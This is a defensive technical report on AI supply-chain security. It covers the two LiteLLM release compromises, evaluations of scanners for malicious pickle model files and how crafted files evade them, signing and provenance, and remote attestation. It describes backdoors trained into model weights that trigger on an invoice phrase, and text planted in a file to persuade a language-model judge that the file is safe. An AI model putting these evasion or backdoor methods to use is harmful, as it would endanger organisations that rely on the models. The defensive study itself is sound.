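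The project replaced its static PyPI credential with trusted publishing. PyPI now accepts a release only from a workflow, a file that lists the steps of a build, that the project has registered, and it gives that workflow a credential that soon expires. A thief who copies the pipeline's environment variables no longer finds a lasting PyPI password, but anyone who can control the registered workflow can still publish.

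From version 1.83.0, the developers also signed their Docker images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that, before October, releases went through a private repository and only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish them.

The developers also brought in Veria Labs to audit the gateway itself and started a bug bounty programme that paid outsiders for reports of serious flaws. LiteLLM (2026) credits the programme with the report of CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw that attackers later exploited. These measures made the gateway safer to run, but an attacker who could publish releases could add malicious code without exploiting a flaw in the gateway.

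### October: from a leaked key to a signed release

The October attack stemmed from a configuration file that someone committed to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. LiteLLM's developers gave this account in a 23 October root-cause analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes at length.

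The platform's agents could open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. To do this, the platform used an unrestricted GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. An agent that proposes changes needs access to one or two repositories at most. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take this token, which gave them an owner's access to every repository.

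The attacker used the owner's token to add workflows that copied secrets out of the build system, and so obtained tokens for two engineers who could publish releases. IT-Administrator reports that the owner's token also let the attacker switch off branch protection, the setting that stops people from overwriting important code without review. The attacker then replaced the release workflow with an altered one.

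The altered workflow built LiteLLM from a repository owned by Berri-AI instead of the real owner, BerriAI, and a reviewer could easily have missed the hyphen. The official source code for 1.107.0 stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the compromise. Socket found independent evidence of the switch in the Docker image's build records, which listed the lookalike repository as the source.

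The last obstacle was the rule that only the office laptop's account could approve a release. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed it so that any two engineers could start and approve one. According to IT-Administrator, they wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. This worked because the new rule required two accounts but included no check that different people were using them.

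It's unclear whether the original rule would have stopped the attack. An owner can usually change a project's release settings, so the attacker might have removed the rule. That would have taken another step, which someone could have noticed.

### The first explanation, and its correction

Reports from 22 October by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator give a different origin for the tokens. LiteLLM's developers had found an unfamiliar account on an internal gateway that was open to the internet, and believed the attacker had copied GitHub tokens from the gateway's logs. The next day's analysis traced the theft to the leaked master key instead, and LiteLLM (2026) now warns that some of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

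Details that appear only in the early reports, such as the claim that the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the build logs, therefore deserve some caution. The evidence for the lookalike repository is stronger because Socket found it separately.

Tokens in logs are still a danger. LiteLLM's developers had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response, which a gateway might then log. A LiteLLM incident report dated 18 March, six days before the first attack, describes a bug that could write users' authorization headers, including their keys, to logs and monitoring systems.

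### What the October release did, and to how many

The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. The malicious Docker images, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", stayed up longer, from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. In October the malware was therefore also delivered through the official Docker image, which had protected its users in March.

Like 1.82.8, this release ran whenever Python started. It searched for cloud keys, browser logins and authentication files for coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor, and it could download more code later. Socket cautions that the attempt to read the gateway's database shows what the attackers wanted but does not establish what they obtained from any particular company.

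Wiz saw the attacker using stolen keys about four and a half hours after the keys left the victims' machines. The attacker tested AWS credentials from build servers and Kubernetes machines to see whether the credentials gave access to AI models, probably to run models at the victims' expense. A company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys could already have been paying for the attacker's use of AI models.

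According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz puts the number of downloads at about 49,000, based on public PyPI statistics. That is plausible given LiteLLM's usual traffic. Wiz says that the package was available from 11:39 to 13:20 UTC, or 101 minutes, and a week has 10,080 minutes. At 23 million downloads a week, people and machines would download all versions together about

23,000,000 × 101 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 230,000

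times in that period. The malicious release would account for about a fifth of them, and most of the rest could be requests for older, pinned versions.

The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 49,000 downloads. A build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies download new releases to examine them. The count also leaves out the Docker images, and one download to a company's internal mirror can supply hundreds of machines. The Record, a news site, wrote of tens of thousands of affected users, but the download count alone can't support that.

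### Which controls held

| Control | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed credentials | Failed at Aqua, which replaced its keys over several days | Failed: the master key still worked after 136 days |
| Pinning the tools in the pipeline | Absent for Trivy | Not tested |
| Separate build environments | Absent | Failed: the attacker added workflows that collected secrets |
| Trusted publishing | Absent: a stolen credential was enough | Failed: the attacker controlled the pipeline |
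| Limits on who can release | Absent for direct uploads to PyPI | Relaxed that week, then met with two stolen tokens |
| Branch protection | Not tested | Failed: an owner's token could switch it off |
| Signed Docker images | Absent | Failed: the pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Clean source code on GitHub | Held, but the attackers didn't use it | Held, but the pipeline built from another repository |
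| Official Docker image | Held | Failed, except in the private registry for enterprise customers |
| Exact version pins chosen by users | Held | Held |

The new controls closed the route that the March attackers had used, because a compromised scanner in October would have found no long-lived PyPI credential. But most of the new controls depended on GitHub accounts and settings, which the attacker could control with an owner's token. Signing had the same weakness, since a signature from the pipeline proves only that the pipeline made the file.

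Both attacks also began with a credential that its owners knew was exposed. Aqua's staff were replacing their credentials when the attacker apparently took the new ones, and LiteLLM's staff had marked the master key for revocation in May. In both cases, someone needed to check that the old keys no longer worked, and better detection would not have helped.

Two incidents can show that a control can fail in a particular way, but not how well it works in general. If trusted publishing or the office laptop stopped other attackers between March and October, there may be no public record of it. The incidents also can't show whether the hardening made the second attack more difficult, because the attacker needed more stolen accounts than in March but found the first key in a public repository.

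They also can't be used to estimate the risk for the invoice company's other packages, because LiteLLM was chosen for this section for having been compromised. The previous section's illustrative 0.1% chance of compromise per package per year looks far too low for LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in seven months, but it isn't necessarily too low for the other packages.

Much of the evidence comes from LiteLLM's developers, who have a commercial interest in how customers see the attacks. However, they published their mistakes, including the unrevoked key, and corrected their first account within two days. Outside researchers could check the malicious packages and the build records, but only the developers could say how long the master key had been exposed or why they had relaxed the release rule.

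### What LiteLLM is changing after October

The developers said in the root-cause analysis that they were revoking every token connected to their internal systems and suppliers. On 30 October, they published *What we are changing after October 21*, which covers why the March hardening didn't prevent the second attack, what failed, and what they have changed or promised to change.

On 23 October they also replaced the key that signs Docker images, and on 15 November they stopped using a stored key. The pipeline now signs each release with a temporary key tied to the pipeline's identity, so an attacker can no longer steal a signing key and use it later. This wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the pipeline itself signed the attacker's release, so the safeguards on the workflow and on the owner's account matter more.

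The new Private Registry, available since 12 November according to LiteLLM (2026), addresses a separate problem. Attackers can study a published fix, perhaps with an AI agent's help, and exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. The developers will therefore release fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. If the invoice company doesn't have access to the registry, it will run the flawed version for longer than companies that do, but the delayed publication may also mean that attackers learn about the flaw later.

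### What the invoice company can take from this

The company should pin the gateway's Docker image by digest. The "latest" tag pointed to a malicious image for two and a half hours in October, and attackers moved Trivy's tags in March, but neither change could have affected a digest. The company should also wait until a release reaches a minimum age before installing it. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out the October version too.

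The company needs to assume that its own scanner could be compromised. The scanner has to read the company's packages and download advisories, but it doesn't need the payment credential or the gateway's keys, so the company should run it on a separate machine. The company should also pin the scanner by hash, like any other package.

If the company gives its coding agents a GitHub token, the token should belong to a dedicated account and cover only the repositories the agents work on. LiteLLM's agent platform could have opened its pull requests with such a token, and the attacker who took it would not have become an owner.

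After an exposure, the company should use a machine that never had the malicious release to revoke every old key before issuing new ones. The agent will stop paying invoices until the new keys are in place, but replacing keys gradually would give an intruder the chance that Aqua's attacker apparently had. Someone should then try each old key to confirm that it fails. The company should also rebuild the affected machines from a clean copy, as Sonatype advised in March, because the malware may have installed more than the .pth file that led to its discovery.

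## Tests of scanners for malicious model files

Pinning and waiting would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, but they do much less against a model that was harmful from its first upload. Suppose the invoice company finds a model that reads scanned bills well, but it doesn't know the publisher and the model is available only as a pickle file. A dependency scanner can't help, because there is no comprehensive public list of harmful models. A model-file scanner instead searches the file for code that a model shouldn't need to run.

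### Lists of functions, and watching the file run

The scanner first has to find the file's pickle instructions, which may be inside an archive or a compressed file. It then reads them without running them and checks the name of every function the file would import against a list. If the bill-reading model's file imports one function that rebuilds tensors and another that runs system commands, the scanner should report the second.

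ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a blocklist of forbidden functions, so it misses harmful functions that its developers haven't listed. PyTorch's weights_only setting and the scanner Fickling use allowlists of permitted functions. An allowlist can stop a new attack, but it also rejects harmless models that need an unlisted function. Picklescan combines both kinds of list.

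Some functions don't clearly belong on either list. Python's getattr, for example, fetches part of an object by name. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless image-recognition models use it to rebuild themselves, although it can also be part of an attack.

Another method is to load the file in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which records system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network). Loading any model produces thousands of harmless system calls, so ModelShield looks for suspicious sequences of calls. One of its 195 patterns matches a program that opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there.

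### Files that scanners couldn't open or understand

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested four scanners: Picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's online version of Picklescan, and Protect AI's online service. The researchers first searched five machine-learning libraries for ways they can end up loading pickle data, and found 22. They then made one file for each, all containing the same obvious system command. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22. Any blocklist contains that command, so the scanners failed because they never reached it. They could not unpack as many kinds of file as the libraries could.

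Liu and colleagues also found nine kinds of malformed file that made a scanner, or the archive software it relied on, stop with an error. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners. The company should therefore reject any file that its scanner can't finish reading.

The last test examined the scanners' lists of forbidden functions. Many ordinary library functions run commands or read files, so an attacker can call one of them instead of a forbidden function. Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use. Protect AI's service did best but missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. The researchers went looking for these functions, so the percentages don't measure the share of real attacks that scanners miss, though an attacker needs only one function that works.

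Protect AI updated its service after receiving some of the findings. In 2026, Ali and Case tested newer versions of Picklescan and ModelScan, along with Fickling and ModelAudit, on 15 functions and ten kinds of file, most of them from this research. Picklescan recognised 11 of the functions but only three kinds of file. ModelAudit did best on files, recognising five kinds. The scanners' lists of functions seem to have improved more than their ability to open files, although some of the 15 functions were obvious.

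### Three flaws in Picklescan

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws that could make Picklescan pass a malicious file. In one, a misleading file extension caused the scanner to misjudge the file (GCVE, *CVE-2025-10155*, 2025). In another, an error in a ZIP archive's checksum stopped the scan (The Hacker News, 2025). In both cases, the victim's software could still load the file.

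The third flaw was in the blocklist. JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) traces it to exact name matching. If the list contained a dangerous package, Picklescan matched the package's name but not the names of the modules inside it.

The flaws affected versions up to 0.0.30. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10156* includes a CISA assessment that reports a working demonstration of the checksum flaw but no use of it in an attack. A company that scans models should therefore update the scanner as promptly as it updates the engine.

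### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

A single allowlist for all models is bound to be too strict for some of them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate list for each machine-learning library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which types of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When someone loads a model made with that library, PickleBall permits those functions and blocks the rest. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added about 2% to loading time.

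Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones, and Ali and Case later ran other tools on the same files. The table combines their results.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | One allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| ModelAudit | Rules applied to the file's contents | 82 | 91 |
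| Picklescan | Blocklist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file | 44 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 | 252 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious file but also refused a fifth of the harmless ones. It loaded every harmless model from 11 of the 16 libraries. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, account for 44 of the 51 refusals, because their files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. The other refusals had several causes, including a function kept only to support old files and a second pickle file that two models opened when they ran. For the invoice company, the refusal rate could be close to zero or well over half, depending on which library it uses.

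PickleBall's perfect score needs a small correction. Ali and Case examined one of the 84 "malicious" files, a model for classifying tweets, and found it harmless, as did Qin and colleagues. PickleBall had blocked the file because none of its lists covered the library the file came from.

A tool that blocks all the known attacks may still miss new ones. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 files, yet researchers have found serious flaws in it, as an earlier section describes.

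### Why the same scanner gets different scores

Fickling did much worse in Ali and Case's test than in Qin and colleagues' test, probably because the two teams used different versions or settings. Ali and Case report that it couldn't open PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. Qin and colleagues found that it could scan 98.9% of their files and missed only 1.2% of the malicious ones it scanned. Both teams found that Fickling flags almost every harmless model, which makes its alarms nearly useless for choosing between models.

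Picklescan's false alarm rate also varies, from 6% in Ali and Case's test to 28.7% in Qin and colleagues'. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless files, including those from PickleBall. Subtracting the false alarms they report for the other files leaves about 95 for the PickleBall set, where Ali and Case counted 16. The counts probably differ because Qin and colleagues also included warnings about functions that are on neither Picklescan's safe list nor its dangerous list.

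Picklescan reportedly missed none of the malicious files it scanned, but that figure excludes seven malicious files it couldn't scan. A company that treated files without a scan result as safe would have loaded them.

Qin and colleagues designed their own scanner, DITTO, to fix both weaknesses of the older scanners. It finds the pickle data with the machine-learning library's own loader, so it opens whatever the library would open. It then simulates the instructions, replacing risky calls with placeholders, and uses a language model to judge whether the file's use of each function looks normal. It scanned all 1,051 files, caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%.

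DITTO's accuracy depended heavily on the language model it used. It missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could write text into a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but one is too few to show how well it would resist others. DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners.

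### What counts as malicious

The 24 files that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1-nano were demonstrations, such as files that print a message to prove they can run code. Similarly, of the 37 malicious files that ModelShield failed to flag, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another nine needed missing software or were written for Windows, four were broken, and one was the harmless tweet classifier. ModelShield caught five more after Ali and Case installed the missing packages.

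Ali and Case count these as failures of the whole system but not of its classification, because ModelShield did not observe any attack that it then judged harmless. The distinction matters less to a user, because the same file may still attack later. A package missing from the test machine may be installed on the company's server, and an attacker can write code that waits for a certain date or input. The company should also reject files that only print a message, since a model has no need to print one and the next version of the file might do something more harmful.

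ModelShield's alarms are more likely to matter. Between March and May 2026, it scanned 105,000 models on Hugging Face and found 41 that Ali and Case confirmed as malicious. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the victim's machine, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. It was presented as a language model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes, so a simple size check would have raised suspicion.

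Of the 41 files that ModelShield had found, ModelAudit detected 38, Fickling 33, Picklescan 23 and ModelScan 12. This comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any files that ModelShield missed. In a fairer check on 10,000 models, Ali and Case inspected everything that any of the other four scanners flagged and found eight malicious files, five of which ModelShield had caught.

### What Hugging Face scans, and what its labels mean

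According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the site checks public files with both its own system and Protect AI's Guardian. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners on the site: Picklescan, Guardian, a scanner from JFrog, and two general malware scanners, ClamAV and VirusTotal.

By April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. The flagged models are not necessarily malicious. In a scan report from Palo Alto Networks, a Keras layer that can execute code is rated "suspicious", but many harmless models have this ability. A layer is rated "unsafe" if the scanner has detected arbitrary code execution in it, but a person may not have checked that result.

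Qin and colleagues found 8,859 files with a valid pickle scan in recent Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and found that none was malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr.

"Unsafe" labels may still be right on less popular files, since popular files are unlikely to be malicious in the first place. But a third of the files carried a "caution" label, and Liu and colleagues warn that users who see many needless warnings may stop reading them. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that some malicious models don't carry Hugging Face's danger label, so a model without the label isn't necessarily safe.

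### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a site scans a million files, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. There are 1,000 malicious files and 999,000 harmless ones, so the scanner produces

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 real alarms

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Only about one alarm in eleven or twelve is for a malicious file, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of files correctly. Harmless files are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many more false alarms than there are malicious files to detect.

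In practice, an even smaller share of alarms can be correct. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which eight (1.4%) were malicious. Malicious files may also make up less than 0.1% of models. ModelShield found 41 among 105,000 models, or about 0.04%, although it would have missed some. At that rate, fewer than 4% of the example scanner's alarms would be correct.

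A second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were as rare as the first scanner's and independent of them, both scanners would flag about 900 malicious files and 100 safe ones, so 90% of the shared alarms would be real. If it repeated all of the first scanner's mistakes, the share would stay at 9%. ModelScan and Picklescan raised the same 16 false alarms on the PickleBall files.

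ModelShield works differently enough to be a useful second check. It takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can process 4,856 models a day. At that rate, one copy would need about 206 days to scan a million files but just over two days to scan the 10,940 that the first scanner flagged. The site would still need another way to catch dormant code, since ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious files in the smaller check.

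The invoice company has a much easier problem. If it considers 20 models a year, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce one false alarm every five years on average, so it can reject every flagged file and choose another model. It can often avoid pickle, because Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in only 9.3% of the recent, popular repositories they examined.

### Backdoors trained into the weights

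A model can also be malicious without containing any harmful code. Someone could train the bill-reading model to return a different account number when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and to work correctly otherwise. This is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are only numbers, so a scanner that looks for forbidden functions won't find it, and converting the file to safetensors won't remove it.

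Running the file in isolation doesn't solve this problem. ModelShield gives each model an artificial input and monitors its system calls, but a model makes the same system calls whether it returns the right account number or a thief's. The artificial input is also very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possible sequences. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years, and the company would still have to recognise the wrong answer.

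Qin and colleagues name backdoored models as one source of supply-chain risk, but they designed DITTO only for attacks that happen while a pickle file loads. The detection rates in this section therefore don't apply to backdoors. A useful test of a backdoor detector would need triggers that the detector's developers didn't choose, and many clean models, including fine-tuned ones, to measure false alarms. Testers should also report whether the detector needs the weights, the training data or a clean copy of the model. The invoice company can usually get the weights of a model it downloads, but rarely the other two.

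The company can still test the model on old invoices and compare the account numbers with its records. That would catch common errors but probably miss a rare trigger, so the company still depends on the payment system's own list of suppliers to guard against one.

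## Signatures, provenance and attestation: what they prove

The invoice company could get its bill-reading model from a publisher it trusts. It would then need to know that the files on its server are the ones the publisher released, which it can check by verifying the publisher's digital signature.

### How a publisher signs a model

A model is usually a folder of files, and a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends a single signature over a list of all the files.

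OpenSSF published a format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), the signature goes in a separate file, so publishers can sign any kind of model without repackaging it. The publisher's signing tool works in five steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file. It can process several files at once and split very large ones into portions.
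2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest with a fixed order and layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software, it records the signature in a public log.
5. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one file beside the model.

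To check a downloaded model, the company's tool first verifies the manifest's signature and the signer's identity. If the publisher used Sigstore, the tool also checks for proof that the signature is in the log. It then computes a new digest of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if everything matches.

### An example with three files

Suppose version 2 of the bill-reading model has three files. An attacker who can write to the company's disk edits the chat template, replaces the tokenizer with the one from version 1, and adds a Python file. The digests in this table are invented and shortened.

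| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| Chat template | a94b | 02fd | Fails because the file has changed |
| Tokenizer | 51d0 | e83a | Fails because version 2 has a different tokenizer |
| Python file | None | 6b77 | Fails because the manifest doesn't list it |

The tool catches the Python file only if it checks for files that the manifest doesn't list. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes an option to ignore unsigned files, but recommends strict checks for production releases. IBM's *Signature verification*, which covers its Granite models, tells users to exclude the folder where Git keeps its records. That is reasonable as long as the engine never loads anything from that folder, because the tool won't notice files an attacker puts there.

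If the attacker also edited the digests in the manifest, the publisher's signature would no longer be valid. But the attacker could validly sign the edited manifest with their own key, so the tool must also check who signed it. IBM has users confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM email address.

An attacker who restores all of version 1, including its signature file, passes all of these checks, because the publisher did sign those files and the log records the signature. If version 2 repaired a flaw in the template, the company would be running the flawed template again. To prevent this, the company can save the root hash of the version it approved, a single digest that covers the whole manifest, and check the files against it each time the engine starts.

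### What the public log adds

A publisher that uses the same signing key for years has to protect it that whole time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the developer or the training workflow proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log records the signature, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

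The log stores its entries in a tree of digests. It hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies one neighbouring digest for each level, or about 30 for a billion entries. The user's tool can then recompute the top digest and compare it with the one the log published. The log's operator cannot alter an old entry without changing the top digest.

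Sigstore's transparency log is meant to expose a rogue insider who signs a model as if the company had released it. The log doesn't stop the insider from signing, so someone at the company has to compare new entries with its planned releases. An attacker who takes over a developer's login can also get a valid certificate, and the log entry will then carry that developer's name.

Entries in the public log show who signed something and when. If the invoice company trains its own model and wants to keep those details private, it can run its own copy of Sigstore or sign with an ordinary key.

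### The gap between checking and loading

The verification tool reads the files before the engine does, so an attacker who changes a file between the two reads gets it past a check that worked correctly. A tool that hashes two gigabytes per second needs almost seven minutes for the 810-gigabyte model in the first section, so the first file it checks is exposed for at least that long before the engine opens it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model both after downloading it and just before loading it. The second check shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

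Read-only storage can prevent an attacker from changing model files between verification and loading if the company does things in the right order. A separate program downloads the model, makes the folder read-only, verifies the files, and only then lets the engine open them. If the program verified the files first, an attacker could still change them before the folder became read-only. The engine's account must not be able to undo the restriction. A storage administrator usually can, so the company also has to protect the administrator's account.

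The other solution is to verify the data as the engine reads it. A Linux feature called fs-verity divides a file into small blocks, typically of four kilobytes, and arranges their digests in a tree like the log's. The operating system checks each block when reading it from disk and won't return one that has changed. The tree is less than 1% of the file's size. But fs-verity computes its digest differently from an ordinary file hash, so the company has to record and sign that value too. An attacker who controls the operating system can also switch the check off.

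For small files such as templates, the loader can read the file into memory, check those bytes and use the same copy. None of these methods covers changes after loading, such as bit flips in GPU memory, or files that the engine loads from elsewhere, such as vLLM's cache directories.

### Containers, tokenizers, templates and adapters

A container image has a manifest that lists a digest for each of its layers, and the image's digest is computed from that manifest. Publishers can sign the image's digest with tools such as Cosign and Notation. VMware, for example, delivers the signatures to the customer's registry with the images.

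An OMS manifest can cover the tokenizer and chat template along with the weights. This matters because altering only the tokenizer could make the engine print a different digit from the one the model generated. If the company replaces the publisher's template with its own approved copy, as an earlier section suggests, it has to sign the copy because the publisher's signature doesn't cover it.

Adapters usually come in separate folders, often from other publishers. Valid signatures on the base model and the adapter don't show that anyone has tested the two together. To address this, the company can sign one manifest for each deployment, listing the root hashes of the base model and the adapter, the digests of the template and the container image, and the engine's settings. The startup script can then block any combination the company hasn't approved.

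Converting or quantizing a model changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, anyone who makes such a change becomes a producer and should sign the result. A company that downloads a quantized model is therefore trusting whoever quantized it as well as the original publisher. It can avoid relying on a third party for this step by converting the model itself from signed files.

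### Provenance: from the file back to its source

A signature identifies who released a package, and provenance records what they built it from. Developers often write provenance in a standard format called in-toto, in which a statement identifies a file by its digest and attaches a claim about it. A provenance claim for the LiteLLM gateway, for instance, would give the source repository, the commit and the build service.

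SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework developed under OpenSSF, grades builds by how hard it is to forge this record.

| Build level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no record at all |
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Anyone who can replace the record can forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A malicious build might interfere with another build or get at the signing key |
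| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | The source itself may be malicious |

Even at level 3, the company has to compare the record with the source it expects. The malicious LiteLLM image of October 2026 carried the project's signature, but its build records listed the lookalike repository. A rule that accepted only the real repository would have rejected the image. The attacker had an owner's access, though, and might have got around such a rule by adding the malicious code to the real repository. The harmful package would then have had accurate provenance.

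Provenance is harder to check for models than for software packages. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a provenance claim as a named party's statement that a given process produced a model from given inputs. A company can test such a claim about a Python package by rebuilding the package. Retraining a model is expensive and rarely produces identical weights, so the company mostly has to trust the publisher. The Coalition responds that a customer who discovers a false claim can stop trusting the publisher, but this does little to deter someone who planned to use the name only once.

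The Coalition also recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication shows that the model went through the official release process.

Other parties can also sign claims about a model, such as a laboratory that has measured how accurately it reads bills. In a proposal for OMS, the developer ralphbean asks whether the publisher's signature should include digests of these claims. If it doesn't, a tester can add a result later without the publisher re-signing the model, but an attacker, or a publisher embarrassed by a bad result, could also delete a claim without invalidating the signature.

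### What a valid signature proves, and what would add to it

A valid signature proves that someone with control of a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the bytes are safe, that the signer made the model, or that the right person was using the account.

In NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, the signer of a model is not always its maker. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, and customers check signatures in the catalogue against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA released those files. Confirming that they match what Meta released would require a signature or published digests from Meta.

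The company also needs to make sure it has the right certificate. For agent skills, NVIDIA directs users to download the certificate from its GitHub repository of skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together. The company should therefore save the certificate once, compare it with a copy from another source, and investigate if it changes.

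Three further checks would give the company more assurance about its software:

- An independent party can build the package from the public source and compare digests. A rebuild of LiteLLM from its official repository would have differed from the malicious releases in both March and October. This requires a build that always gives the same result, which developers have to design for, since even a timestamp in the package changes its digest. The method also works for some model conversions, but not for training.
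- The company can compare the contents of the package with the public source, file by file. Python packages consist largely of readable code, so a comparison could have revealed the extra .pth file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 even if the build wasn't repeatable. Compiled libraries are much harder to compare this way.
- A second person can review and approve each release. In October, the attacker met a rule of this kind with two stolen tokens. The approver's key should therefore be on a separate physical device, which *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the OMS tool, lists among its supported options.

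Malicious code hidden in the public source can pass the rebuild and the comparison, and a reviewer may overlook it. None of the three checks reveals a backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights.

### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA reports that it has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to sign its models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* also describes all of these models as signed, but another NVIDIA page, which may be older, says only that the company has started signing them and aims eventually to sign them all. Customers can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for its badge.

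A signature helps only if someone checks it. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, which would catch a damaged download. Customers have to check the publisher's signature themselves, as a separate step.

HiddenLayer, which helped design OMS, says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is adopting the format. This suggests that adoption is still in progress, and the statement doesn't include the share of models that are signed. The evidence for Hugging Face is weaker, because Sigstore says in its announcement only that the software makes it possible to check signatures at upload. Publishers don't need to wait for these sites, because they can upload a signature file like any other file. IBM does this for some of its Granite models.

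If the bill-reading model has no signature, the invoice company can sign its own copy after testing it. This signature does not prove where the model came from, but it lets the company detect any later change.

### Attestation: checking a machine that someone else runs

If the company rents a GPU server to run the signed model, the provider's administrators could replace the engine or read the invoices in memory, and a signature on the files would not reveal it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor run the company's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area with encrypted memory that the provider's software cannot read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data.

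Remote attestation lets the company check that the server really has such an environment before sending it anything. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The company's program sends a random number, so that the server can't reply with an old report.
2. The CPU measures the software that starts inside the protected environment by computing digests of it. It signs a report with these digests, its own firmware version and the random number, using a key that the chipmaker has certified.
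3. The GPU supplies a signed report on its own firmware and configuration.
4. The company's program checks the certificates, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and rejects outdated firmware.
5. The program then sends the invoices, or the key that decrypts the weights, over a connection tied to the signed report.

Several organisations may take part in the fourth step. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA runs a verification service, a store of reference measurements and a service that reports whether a certificate is still valid.

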